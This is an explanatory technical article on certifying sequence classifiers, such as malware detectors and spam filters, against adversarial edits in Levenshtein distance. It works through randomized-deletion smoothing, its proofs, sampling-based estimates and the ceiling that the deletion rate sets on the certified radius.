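# Robustness certificates in Levenshtein edit distance: randomized deletion and Lipschitz bounds

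## What a certificate in edit distance guarantees

A sequence classifier assigns a string of symbols, of any length, to one of a fixed set of classes. Some malware detectors classify the raw bytes of an executable file as malicious or benign, while spam filters and topic classifiers take the words or characters of a text. Most sequence classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can often make them give a wrong answer by changing the input slightly. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. An edit distance counts the elements an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace.

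### Edits, distance and the ball around an input

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-element deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one into the other. With characters as the elements, "cash" is at distance 1 from "cas" (one deletion), "crash" (one insertion) and "c4sh" (one substitution). It is at distance 2 from "c4sh!", which takes one substitution and one insertion.

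*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines the distance recursively, which also gives a way to compute it. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If the first elements match, the distance is the same as between the strings left after removing both. If they differ, the distance is 1 plus the smallest of the distances left after removing the first element of the first string (a deletion), of the second string (an insertion), or of both (a substitution). For "cash" and "crash", removing the shared "c" leaves "ash" and "rash". Removing the "r" then leaves two copies of "ash", at distance 0, so the total is 1.

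An element can be a byte, a character, a word or a token. Replacing "cash" with "money" takes one edit if the elements are words and five if they are characters, so a radius of 3 words is a different guarantee from a radius of 3 bytes.

The ball of radius r around a string is the set of all strings within distance r of it. With an alphabet of 26 lowercase letters, the ball of radius 1 around "cash" holds 231 strings: 4 made by deletion, 100 by substitution, 126 by insertion, and "cash" itself.

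Levenshtein distance is a metric, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, so it is symmetric. A deletion undoes an insertion, and the distance between two strings is the same in both directions. Defenders rely on this symmetry because they see only the received string, not the original, and compute the certificate around it. If the attacker made at most r edits, the original lies in the ball of radius r around the received string, so a certificate of radius r proves that both get the same class. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the symmetry disappears when the attacker may only insert or only delete. If the attacker can only insert words, the defender has to certify the received text against deletions, because deletions lead back to the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski,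 2026) calls the set that the defender must cover the inverse ball.

### Why counting changed positions fails

Hamming distance, which is simpler, counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. It is the right measure for an attacker who only overwrites characters, but not for one who inserts them. Putting a 0 in front of 12345678 gives 012345678, which is longer than the original, so the Hamming distance between them is undefined. If the classifier trims its input to eight digits, it receives 01234567, which differs from the original at every position. The Hamming distance is then 8, while the Levenshtein distance is 2 (insert the 0, delete the 8). In a file of a million bytes, one byte inserted near the start can change the byte at almost every position.

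The distances common in image research have the same weakness, and they also don't suit discrete data such as bytes and words. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which introduced certificates for sequence classifiers against all three kinds of edit, points out that these distances are based on adding a small vector of real numbers to the input. Adding 0.07 to a byte does not produce a byte, and addition is not defined for words.

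Any string reachable from the input by r substitutions is also within r edits of it, so a Levenshtein certificate of radius r implies a Hamming certificate of the same radius. The reverse does not hold, because a Hamming certificate of radius 50, for example, does not cover even a single insertion.

That gap matters because attackers also insert and delete. *RS-Del* (Huang and colleagues) observes that the published attacks on malware detectors alter programs in many ways, all of which come down to inserting, deleting and substituting bytes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same approach to text, states that inserting a single word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions, and cites two published attacks, BAE-I and Clare, that go beyond substitution. In one of its examples, Clare fooled an undefended model by inserting two words into a spam message.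 The *CERT-ED* classifier labelled the altered message "spam" with a certified radius of 3 words. Since the original is only 2 edits away, it must get the same label.

Before 2023, nearly all certificates for discrete inputs covered only substitutions, and many of those allowed only synonyms. *RS-Del* lists two exceptions. One handled small sets of string-rewriting rules for a single type of recurrent network, and the other handled point clouds, which are unordered sets and much easier to analyse than sequences. Most certificates were limited to substitutions partly because interval bound propagation, which many of the earlier text certificates used, assumes an input of fixed length.

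### Radius, clean accuracy and certified accuracy

A classifier f assigns the class f(x) to an input x. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within Levenshtein distance r of x. The certified radius is the largest r for which a given method can prove this. If a spam filter labels "cash" as spam with a certified radius of 1, then it also labels as spam all 231 strings of lowercase letters within distance 1 of "cash", including "crash" and "cast".

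This definition does not require the label to be correct. A filter that returns "spam" for every input has an unlimited certified radius but is useless, so researchers report accuracy alongside the radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

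Suppose a test set has five messages. The filter classifies four correctly, with certified radii of 3, 1, 1 and 0, and misclassifies the fifth with a radius of 4. Clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% at radius 1, 20% at radii 2 and 3, and zero at radius 4, because the only prediction with a radius of 4 is wrong. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, and researchers usually compare methods by how fast it falls.

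### Attack results, probable guarantees and certain ones

Three quite different statements go under the name of robustness, and they are easy to confuse because each often appears as an accuracy figure.

The weakest evidence of robustness is accuracy under known attacks. Researchers run a set of attacks against the classifier and report how often it still gives the right answer. The figure covers only those attacks, and a better one may do more damage. *RS-Del* notes that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, months before it took place, and thirteen other defences shortly after.

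A probabilistic certificate comes from a method that draws random samples, so the radius it reports is random. The method guarantees that this radius is valid with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number that the user picks. *CERT-ED* uses 5%. If the radius is valid, no attack inside it can succeed. α is an upper limit on the chance that the defender's sampling produces an invalid radius, not the share of attacks that succeed. Among 1,000 certificates issued at the 5% level, at most 50 would be invalid on average, though the true number may be far lower.

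A deterministic certificate involves no sampling. If the theorem behind it is correct and the computation is exact, the predicted class cannot change inside the radius. This is the strongest of the three guarantees.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recently proposed a weaker guarantee. Smoothing-based certificates need roughly 2,000 runs of the model for each input, and their method replaces these with a test that takes little compute and is calibrated on a few hundred examples. On average over many future inputs, at most a fraction α will both pass the test and have had their class flipped by an attacker. They call this a marginal guarantee, as opposed to a pointwise one. The error rate can be much higher than α for a rare class or an unusual input, so the guarantee does not certify any particular file or message.

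A certifier, whether probabilistic or deterministic, may also fail to certify an input that is robust. A sound certifier never approves an input that an attacker could flip, and a complete one also approves every input that no attacker could flip. The certifiers for edit distance aim to be sound but not complete. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues describe a certifier that either asserts that the prediction is constant in the ball or declines to assert anything, which is not evidence that the input is vulnerable. *SoK* (2020), a broader survey, sorts all methods by completeness and then by determinism, and lists no method known at the time that was both complete and probabilistic.

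How much this matters shows up in one experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They trained small convolutional networks on AG-News, a collection of news items in four topics, and measured robustness to a single character edit on 1,000 test items, averaging over three training runs. In one configuration the results were:

| Measure | Share of test items |
|---|---|
| Correct on unmodified text | 74.80% |
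| Still correct under the attack Charmer | 62.20% |
| Correct on every string within one edit, by exhaustive check | 62.07% |
| Correct and certified by their method | 38.80% |

The third row gives the true robustness, which lies between the other measures of robustness. The attack slightly overstates it because it missed a few strings that would have worked. The certificate understates it by a wide margin, since at least 23 of every 100 items were correct and robust but the method could not prove it. Readers therefore can't tell from a low certified accuracy alone whether the classifier is fragile or the proof is loose.

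### Two ways to avoid checking every string

Exhaustive checking is sound and complete, and it is feasible for one character edit on a short text. In the AG-News experiment, it required running the network on up to 85,686 variants of a single item. At two edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran out of time. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for executables because, by the count in *RS-Del*, more than 10^606 files lie within 128 byte edits of a 10 KB file. Any practical certificate has to cover the whole ball without checking every input in it, and two ideas make that possible.

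Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into one that is easier to reason about. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the class with the most votes. Its score for a class is the probability that the base classifier picks that class on a random copy. If two inputs are close, the random process often turns them into the same copy, on which the base classifier must give the same answer. The scores of neighbouring inputs therefore cannot be far apart, whatever the base classifier is. Suppose one edit can move a score by at most 0.1, and "spam" has a score of 0.9. After three edits its score is still at least 0.6, a majority, so the certified radius is at least 3. After four edits it could be 0.5, which is no longer a majority, so the proof covers only three edits. The random alteration need not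 resemble the attack, and for edit distance, deleting elements at random is enough to cover insertions and substitutions as well. Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, so it works with large models, but estimating the scores takes thousands of runs and makes the guarantee probabilistic.

The other approach bounds the classifier's own scores instead of using votes. The margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, and the prediction holds against that rival as long as the margin stays above zero. If a single edit to any string provably changes the margin by at most G, then G is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, and an attacker needs at least margin/G edits to close the gap. Rounding down gives the radius, so a margin of 2.3 with G = 1 certifies 2 edits. (If the quotient is a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie, which subtracting one from the radius rules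 out.) With several rival classes, the smallest radius counts. One run of the network gives all the margins, so certification takes very little compute. Researchers had used this argument for image classifiers since 2017, but their bounds assumed inputs made of real numbers in a space of fixed dimension. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend it to text by bounding each layer of a convolutional network separately, using a version of Levenshtein distance that applies to sequences of vectors. The hard part is proving a small enough G, because nearly every radius rounds down to zero if G is too large, but the certificate is false if an edit can change the margin by more than G.

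### Edit count and meaning

Both kinds of certificate are stated in numbers of edits, which are only a rough measure of what people care about. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", which becomes "He loves cat" or "He hates cat" when one word is changed. A sentiment classifier with a radius-1 certificate on the first sentence must give all three the same label, so at least one label must be wrong. On such a task a larger certified radius is not always better, because past a certain point the classifier must be ignoring a difference it should notice. How soon that happens depends on the task. *CERT-ED* contrasts sentiment, which can depend on one adjective, with fake news detection, which tends to draw on features spread over a whole article.

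Many edits can also leave the meaning or function of an input unchanged. An attacker who paraphrases every sentence of an article makes hundreds of edits but keeps the meaning. Some attacks on malware detectors make millions of byte edits to a program without changing what it does, far more than a certificate of 128 bytes, or even several hundred, covers. *RS-Del* defends edit distance on the ground that many other attacks repeat small local changes, so the number of edits grows roughly with the attacker's effort. That argument is reasonable for those attacks but does not apply to the others.

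For malware, the ball also contains many files that are useless to an attacker because they crash or no longer do anything malicious. A certificate that includes them is still sound, but its radius is smaller than one might prove if it were possible to describe exactly which files still work. Huang and colleagues consider such a description infeasible because functionally equivalent programs are hard even to specify.

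## How deleting elements at random yields a Levenshtein certificate

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to edit distance by deleting elements at random. The proof that the resulting certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions uses only elementary probability.

### The mechanism and the two numbers in the proof

Take an input x with n elements. The mechanism deletes each element with probability p_del, independently of the others, and the survivors close up in their original order. A deletion pattern that keeps k particular elements and removes the other n − k has probability

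p_del^(n−k) · (1 − p_del)^k

At p_del = 0.9, a 1,000-word article shrinks to about 100 words. Short strings such as "cash" are useful only for illustrating the arithmetic. With letters as its elements, "cash" has 16 deletion patterns, and all four letters are deleted 66% of the time.

We write μ for the probability that the base classifier outputs the predicted class on a random thinned copy of x. Computing μ exactly would mean summing over 2^n deletion patterns, so smoothing relies on sampling, but the proof is easier to follow if we treat μ as known.

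The other number is ν, the score that the predicted class must keep. In the basic case ν is 1/2, because no other class can have more votes than a class with half of them. This is the exact threshold for two classes, but when there are more, a class can win with less than half. Huang and colleagues also let the defender move the threshold. If missing a malicious program is far worse than a false alarm, the defender can let "malicious" win with only 5% of the votes, which makes ν 0.05 for "malicious" and 0.95 for "benign".

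The proof must show how low the score of an altered input x′ can be, given that x has score μ. It assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so the bound must hold for every base classifier with that score at x, whatever its architecture. The radius, however, depends on μ, and a low μ gives a small radius or none. A model trained on whole inputs usually does badly when 90% of the input is missing, so Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on thinned copies.

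### A single edit

Suppose an adversary replaces one element of x to produce x′. With probability p_del, the mechanism deletes the element at that position. The remaining elements of x and x′ are then identical, and the mechanism deletes from them by the same rule, so the base classifier outputs the predicted class equally often on both. The random copies can differ only when the mechanism keeps the element at that position, which happens with probability 1 − p_del. Even if the base classifier then outputs the predicted class on every copy of x and no copy of x′, the score falls by no more than 1 − p_del. If x has a score of μ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, the score of x′ is at least 0.85.

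An insertion can lower the score by slightly less. Suppose the adversary turns "cash" into "crash". The mechanism deletes the "r" with probability 0.9, and what is left then follows the same distribution as a thinned copy of "cash", which the base classifier assigns to the predicted class 95% of the time. So the score of "crash" is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The same comparison works in reverse for a deletion. Suppose x is "crash", with a score of 0.95, and the adversary deletes the "r". The mechanism also deletes the "r" from x nine times out of ten, and the resulting copy could equally have come from "cash". The copies that keep the "r" contribute at most 0.1 to the score of 0.95, so the others contribute at least 0.85, and the score of "cash" is at least 0.85 / 0.9 ≈ 0.944.

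### Why the noise contains no insertions or substitutions

Random deletion can defend against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, because nearby inputs only have to produce similar distributions of copies. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the defence must itself insert and substitute at random. Deletion makes the distributions similar for each type of single edit. If the adversary inserted an element, deletion can remove it from the altered input. If the adversary deleted an element, deletion can remove the same element from the original. For a substitution, deletion can remove the old element from the original and the new element from the altered input.

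The alternatives to deletion are mostly worse. Random substitutions never change the length, so "cash" and "crash" would have no randomized copies in common, and a single insertion could take the score from 1 to 0. Random insertions can turn "cash" into "crash", but only by choosing the right letter and the right place, whereas a deletion only has to remove a letter that is already there. *AdaptDel* (Huang and colleagues) notes that a ball in edit distance contains sequences of different lengths, so the mechanism must be able to change the length. Deletion also shortens the input, which reduces the computation needed for each run of the base classifier.

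Noise that resembles the attack does not guarantee a certificate either. Text-CRS, a framework that permutes and perturbs words in embedding space, claims to certify robustness to limited word substitutions, insertions and deletions, one type at a time. Huang and colleagues calculate in *CERT-ED* that these certificates have radius zero in edit distance for any text of more than two words.

### Pairing up the deletion patterns of two inputs

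With several edits of different kinds it is less obvious which copies to compare, and here the proof turns to the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence obtainable from both inputs by deletions alone. Take words as the elements, and let the adversary change

"claim your free prize now" (x) into "claim a prize now" (x′).

This takes two edits, a substitution and a deletion. The longest common subsequence is "claim prize now", with length L = 3.

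Some deletion patterns remove both "your" and "free" from x, and some remove "a" from x′. These patterns can keep or delete each of the three words the sentences share, so there are eight for each sentence. Each pattern for x has a partner for x′ that keeps the same shared words. Partners produce identical copies, so the base classifier must give them the same label. *RS-Del* proves in Lemma 4 that such a pairing exists for any two sequences. The proof numbers the elements of the longest common subsequence in each input and pairs the patterns that keep the same numbers.

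Partners differ slightly in probability because x′ is one word shorter. To produce "claim now" from x, the mechanism deletes three words and keeps two, which has probability 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729. From x′ it deletes only two words, with probability 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081. The second probability is 1/0.9 times the first, and this ratio is the same for all eight pairs. In general, a pattern for x′ is p_del^(|x′|−|x|) times as probable as its partner for x, where |x| is the length of x.

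The paired patterns of x are exactly those that delete both "your" and "free", so their total probability is 0.9² = 0.81, and the unpaired patterns have probability 0.19. At worst, the base classifier outputs the predicted class on every unpaired copy. The unpaired patterns then supply 0.19 of the score of 0.95, and the paired patterns supply the other 0.76. The corresponding patterns of x′ contribute 0.76 / 0.9 = 0.844 to its score. The unpaired patterns of x′ can only add to this, so the score of x′ is at least 0.844.

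The same steps for any pair of inputs give Theorem 5 of *RS-Del*:

score of x′ ≥ p_del^(|x′|−|x|) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(|x|−L))

The paper writes the exponent |x| − L in terms of the distance that counts only insertions and deletions, which comes to the same thing. (One line of the paper's appendix has a minus sign in front of the last power. The plus sign in the theorem is correct.)

### From one pair to the whole ball

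To cover the whole ball of radius r, the next step is to replace the lengths and the common subsequence with counts of edits. Suppose the adversary makes s substitutions, a insertions and d deletions. The elements of x that the adversary leaves alone number |x| − s − d, and they form a common subsequence of x and x′. The length changes by a − d. Putting both into Theorem 5 gives

score of x′ ≥ p_del^(a−d) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(s+d))

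This is Corollary 6 of *RS-Del* with the labels "insertion" and "deletion" swapped. Huang and colleagues count the operations that turn x′ back into x, so what they call an insertion is a deletion by the adversary.

They also state the corollary as an equality with the bound in Theorem 5, which is slightly too strong. For example, two edits turn "ab" into "ba", either two substitutions or one deletion and one insertion. The longest common subsequence has length 1, so by Theorem 5 the score falls by at most 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The formula with s = 2 allows a fall of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The elements that the adversary leaves unchanged always form a common subsequence, but not always the longest one, and a shorter one gives a weaker bound. The certificate is still valid because the formula can only overestimate how far the score could fall.

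Among all mixtures of r edits, r substitutions make the bound lowest, because one substitution both takes an element of x out of the common subsequence and puts a foreign element into x′, while a deletion or an insertion does only one of these. Replacing one substitution with a deletion leaves s + d unchanged but lowers a − d by one, which divides the whole bound by p_del and so raises it, as long as the bracket is positive (otherwise there is nothing to certify). Replacing it with an insertion shrinks the negative part of the bound, the part with μ − 1, by a factor of p_del and leaves the positive part unchanged, so the bound also rises.

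With s = r and no other edits, the formula becomes Theorem 7:

score of x′ ≥ μ − 1 + p_del^r

For substitutions alone, the bound follows directly because p_del^r is the probability that the mechanism deletes all r replaced elements. The common-subsequence argument shows that no other mixture of r edits gives a lower bound. Because the bound decreases as r grows, it also holds for any smaller number of edits.

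The prediction is safe as long as μ − 1 + p_del^r is at least ν, or in other words as long as p_del^r ≥ 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because log p_del is negative, and rounding down gives the certified radius:

R = floor( log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del )

For μ = 0.95, ν = 0.5 and p_del = 0.9 the quotient is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the radius is 5. As a check, after five edits the score is at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.590 = 0.540. After six the bound is 0.481, and the proof has run out. (As with Lipschitz bounds, a whole-number quotient can mean a tie at the last edit.)

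Comparing the score with 1/2 is wasteful when there are many classes. Suppose a topic classifier gives "sports" a score of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.1. The formula above yields a radius of 2, though "sports" is a long way ahead. Huang and colleagues in *CERT-ED* also limit how far the runner-up can rise. The pairing argument, applied to all the votes that the runner-up does not get, shows that r edits can add at most 1 − p_del^r to its score. If μ₂ is that score, the prediction holds while μ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ μ₂ + (1 − p_del^r), and the radius becomes

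R = floor( log((2 + μ₂ − μ) / 2) / log p_del )

For the sports article, this radius is 3. The formula can also certify a class with less than half the votes. For example, the radius is 1 when the top class gets 0.45 of the votes and the runner-up gets 0.15. With two classes, μ₂ is 1 − μ, and the formula reduces to the one in *RS-Del* with ν = 1/2.

### Radii against adversaries with fewer operations

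The edit-count formula applies directly to adversaries who can use only some types of edit. For example, an attacker may be able to append or insert bytes but not overwrite them, because overwriting would break the program.

If the adversary only inserts, the bound after r edits is p_del^r · μ. With the same numbers as before, it is 0.505 after six insertions and 0.454 after seven, so the radius is 6, one more than when all edit types are allowed.

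If the adversary only deletes, the radius rises to 21. The bound is then 1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^r. The other classes start with 5% of the votes, and each deletion multiplies their share by at most 1/0.9. After 21 deletions they have at most 46%, and a 22nd could take them past half. Deletion is a weak attack because it makes x′ a subsequence of x, so every copy of x′ is also a possible copy of x.

The analysis above assumes that x is the clean input, which the adversary then alters. A deployed filter instead computes μ on the input it receives. Undoing insertions requires deletions, and vice versa, so the insertion and deletion radii swap.

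| Operations open to the adversary | Bound on the score after r edits to a clean x | Radius around the clean input | Radius around the received input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions, alone or with any others | μ − 1 + p_del^r | 5 | 5 |
| Insertions only | p_del^r · μ | 6 | 21 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^r | 21 | 6 |
| Insertions and deletions | p_del^r · μ | 6 | 6 |

The published tables are easy to misread on this point. *RS-Del* describes x′ as the perturbed input but labels each row by the operations that turn x′ back into x, so its row for insertions, whose value here is 21, applies to an adversary who deletes. *CERT-ED* also has 21 in the row for insertions, but there x is the received text and x′ is the original, so the label describes the adversary's operations.

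The last row of the table needs a condition. When the adversary can both insert and delete, the worst case always consists entirely of insertions or entirely of deletions, and *RS-Del* gives only the formula for insertions. That formula gives the smaller radius whenever μ + ν is at least 1, which always holds at ν = 1/2 but can fail if the defender lowers the threshold. For example, with p_del = 0.9, μ = 0.9 and a threshold of ν = 0.05 for "malicious", the formula in the paper's table gives a radius of 27, but the radius against deletions alone is 21. An attack with 22 deletions can in fact change the prediction. Suppose a base classifier answers "benign" exactly when a copy contains none of 22 particular elements, each of which occurs only once. The mechanism deletes all 22 with probability 0.098, so "malicious" starts with a score of 0.902. Once the adversary deletes those elements, the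 score is zero. The row is correct if it uses the smaller of the two radii. The formula for all three operations does not have this problem.

### How much the proof gives away

Proofs for randomized smoothing usually find the exact worst case with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For a given pair x and x′, one ranks all possible copies by the ratio of their probability under x to their probability under x′. The worst-case base classifier outputs the predicted class only on the highest-ranked copies, with just enough of them included for their total probability under x to reach μ. Its score at x′ is the lowest that any base classifier with score μ at x can have. With Gaussian noise on images, the ranking depends only on how far a copy lies along the line from x to x′, so the worst case is a short formula in the distance between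 x and x′.

Deletion is much harder to analyse because several deletion patterns can produce the same copy ("an" arises from "banana" in three ways). The probability of a copy therefore depends on how many times it occurs as a subsequence of the input. Ranking the copies would require that count in both x and x′ for up to 2^n copies, and again for every other x′ in the ball. Huang and colleagues write that this approach "seems insurmountable" because of the geometry of the edit distance neighbourhood. They contrast it with point clouds, where edit distance reduces to counting elements and the Neyman-Pearson argument gives a tight certificate.

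So the certificate uses a bound that may lie below the true minimum. It counts every unpaired copy of x as a vote for the predicted class and every unpaired copy of x′ as a vote against. Both steps can only lower the bound, so the certificate is sound. But the same string may appear among the unpaired copies on both sides, and no classifier can label it both ways. For "ab" and "ba", if the pairing uses "a" as the common subsequence, the copy "b" is unpaired on both sides, with probability 0.09. The two inputs produce every copy equally often except the full strings "ab" and "ba", which have probability 0.01. The score can therefore fall by at most 0.01, whereas Theorem 5 allows a fall of 0.10 and the bound from edit counts allows 0.19.

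The bound is tighter for the ball as a whole, because it only has to match the worst x′ in it. Suppose a text never uses the character "#", and the base classifier outputs the predicted class unless the copy contains a "#". Then μ = 1. If the adversary overwrites r characters with "#", the score becomes p_del^r, which is exactly the lower bound in Theorem 7. A similar construction works for some values of μ below 1 if the overwritten characters occur nowhere else in the text. So no formula in μ, p_del and r alone can improve on Theorem 7 for all inputs. A larger certificate would have to depend on the contents of x.

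Executables allow more of this overlap than these examples do. A long file may use all 256 byte values many times, so a copy that includes the adversary's new byte can often also be produced from the original file, with the same value taken from somewhere nearby. The proof does not count this overlap, and how much this omission reduces the certified radius on real files is unknown.

Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that the loss is small, at least for substitutions. They compare deletion with randomized ablation, an earlier mechanism that masks a fixed fraction of the elements and covers only substitutions. The certificate for ablation is provably tight. At the same rate and μ, the bound for deletion is at least as high, because masking a fixed number of elements makes it a little less likely that all the altered ones are hidden together. With ten elements and a rate of 0.9, ablation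 leaves one element visible. If five elements are altered, it hides them all with probability 0.5, compared with 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for deletion. With 1,000 elements the probabilities are 0.5898 and 0.5905, so deletion has almost no advantage on long inputs. Deletion also did better than ablation in their malware experiments, and they conclude that its certificates for substitutions are tight or nearly tight in practice.

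The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A tight certificate for ablation is the best that can be proved from masked copies, which still show the position of every surviving element. Deletion hides these positions, so the copies of x and x′ overlap more, and the best possible certificate for deletion could be considerably larger than the one in Theorem 7.

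## Estimating the radius by sampling, and the ceiling set by the deletion rate

The radius formula uses μ, the score of the predicted class, but computing μ exactly would require evaluating all 2^n deletion patterns. A 20-word sentence has about a million patterns, a 38-word news item has 275 billion, and a million-byte file has a number of patterns more than 300,000 digits long. Defenders therefore estimate μ from a few thousand copies with random deletions. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of copies, not on the length of the input.

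### Two batches of samples

The procedure comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who developed it for images with Gaussian noise. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues use it with random deletion:

1. Draw 1,000 thinned copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the class with the most votes as the prediction.
2. Draw another 4,000 copies and count the votes for that class.
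3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on μ at level 1 − α, with α = 0.05.
4. Put this bound into the radius formula in place of μ. If the bound is below the threshold ν, the formula gives a negative number, and the procedure abstains.

*CERT-ED* uses the same sample sizes. Using a lower bound on μ is safe because the radius rises with μ, so an underestimate can only shrink the radius.

Suppose "spam" gets 3,800 of the 4,000 votes. This gives an estimate of 0.95 for μ and a lower bound of about 0.944. At a deletion rate of 90%, the radius computed from the lower bound is 5, the same as if μ were known to be 0.95. At 99.5%, it is 117 instead of 119.

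The second batch has to be separate because choosing the class from the same copies would bias the count. Suppose two classes each have a true score of exactly 1/2. For either class, the chance that 4,000 copies give a lower bound above 1/2 is just under 5%. A defender who picked the winner and computed its bound from the same copies would make an error whenever either class's bound exceeded 1/2, which is nearly 10% of the time. With a fresh batch, only the class already chosen can cause an error. If the first batch picks the wrong class, the defender will usually abstain after the second.

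With two classes and ν = 1/2, the predicted class needs at least 2,053 of the 4,000 votes to avoid an abstention. On Sleipnir2, a collection of about 70,000 Windows programs, Huang and colleagues report abstentions on at most 0.2% of test files at deletion rates up to 99.5%, and on 3.4% at 99.9%. Their pseudocode compares the bound with the class's decision threshold instead of ν. The threshold equals ν only if the two classes' thresholds add up to 1, so an implementation should use ν. When the predicted class gets too few votes, *CERT-ED*, also by Huang and colleagues, keeps the prediction and reports a radius of zero instead of abstaining.

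The formula for many classes also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's score, and both bounds must hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues simplify this by using one minus the lower bound on the top class's score as the upper bound, since the runner-up can get at most the votes that the top class does not.

### What the probability 1 − α covers

With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws alone, the procedure either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's class with a valid radius. The draws must be independent of the input, because an attacker who could predict them might find an input for which they produce a wrong class or an invalid radius.

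The 5% error rate is a share of all runs, including abstentions, so 95% is not the chance that a certificate already issued is valid. Corollary 8 of *RS-Del* is easy to misread this way because it starts from a class and radius that the procedure has returned. Suppose the first batch picks a class whose true score is just below 1/2. The procedure then abstains about 95% of the time, and every certificate it does issue is false.

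The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a single edit may still change the base model's prediction on the whole input.

Even the smoothed classifier is an idealisation, because it returns the class with the highest exact score, while a deployed filter counts a finite number of votes. With μ = 1 and a deletion rate of 99.5%, an attacker who makes 137 edits may lower the score to 0.503. The smoothed classifier still returns the same class, as the certificate guarantees, but a vote among 1,000 copies would then pick the wrong one of two classes about four times in ten. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness for images, where an attack just inside the radius can make their prediction algorithm abstain often. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. For random deletion, a defender can do this by raising ν to 0.55, which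 reduces the largest possible radius at 99.5% deletion from 138 to 119 but keeps the chance of a wrong vote anywhere inside it below one in a thousand.

### The ceiling

Suppose the base classifier gives the same answer on every thinned copy, so that μ = 1. With ν = 1/2, the radius is then

R = floor( log(1/2) / log p_del )

which is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p_del), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula for many classes has the same ceiling.

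Once p_del^r falls below one half, most copies contain something the adversary chose, and the votes on the original input do not rule out a wrong answer on all of those copies. The earlier example with the character "#" shows that no sharper proof based on vote shares alone can remove this ceiling. With Gaussian noise on images, by contrast, the radius grows without bound as μ approaches 1, and only the number of samples limits it.

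With deletion, 4,000 samples are almost enough to reach the ceiling. If all 4,000 votes agree, the lower bound on μ is 0.05^(1/4000) ≈ 0.99925, because for any smaller μ the chance of 4,000 matching votes would be below 5%. The table shows the radius the formula gives for this value at each deletion rate, along with the rate's effect on a 20-word sentence.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling (μ = 1) | Radius from 4,000 unanimous votes | Words left out of 20, on average | Share of copies with no words left |
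|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 1 | 36% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 691 | 0.02 | 98% |

For the first five rates, these radii equal the medians that Huang and colleagues measured on Sleipnir2. At 99.9%, their median was 688. At those five rates, then, at least half of the test files reached the largest radius the procedure allows, and a median radius of 137 bytes mostly reflects the choice of p_del. The votes do not have to be unanimous, since 3,994 out of 4,000 are enough for a radius of 137 at 99.5%.

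Extra samples therefore increase the certified radius very little. At a 99.5% deletion rate, 100 unanimous votes certify 126 edits and 1,000 certify 137. A radius of 138 requires 4,226 unanimous votes, and 139 cannot be certified with any number of votes. A stricter α also reduces the radius very little. Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%, compared with 5% in *RS-Del*, and with 4,000 unanimous votes their value would leave the first five radii in the table unchanged.

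The ceiling for a class is log ν / log p_del, so a defender who cares more about one class can raise its ceiling by lowering its threshold ν. At 99.5% deletion, a threshold of 0.05 for "malicious" raises the ceiling for malicious files to 597 bytes and lowers it for benign files to 10. A lower ν also makes the radius more sensitive to stray votes. When μ drops from 1 to 0.99, the radius shrinks by 4 bytes at ν = 1/2, but by 138 bytes at ν = 0.01, from 918 to 780.

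### What a larger radius costs

With ν fixed, only a higher deletion rate can raise the ceiling, but that leaves the base classifier fewer elements to read. To certify r edits, at most about 0.69/r of the elements can be kept, so an input of n elements shrinks to about 0.69 × n/r. Certifying edits to 1% of the elements therefore leaves about 69 of them on average, and certifying edits to 10% leaves about 7, regardless of the input's length.

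High deletion rates affect short inputs most. At a rate of 97%, more than half of the copies of any 20-word sentence are empty. The base classifier gives the same answer for every empty copy, so the smoothed classifier puts all 20-word sentences in the same class. The same happens to every input with no more elements than the ceiling. At 90%, this includes texts of up to six words. AG-News items average 38 words, of which about four remain at that rate, while IMDB film reviews average 231 words and keep about 23.

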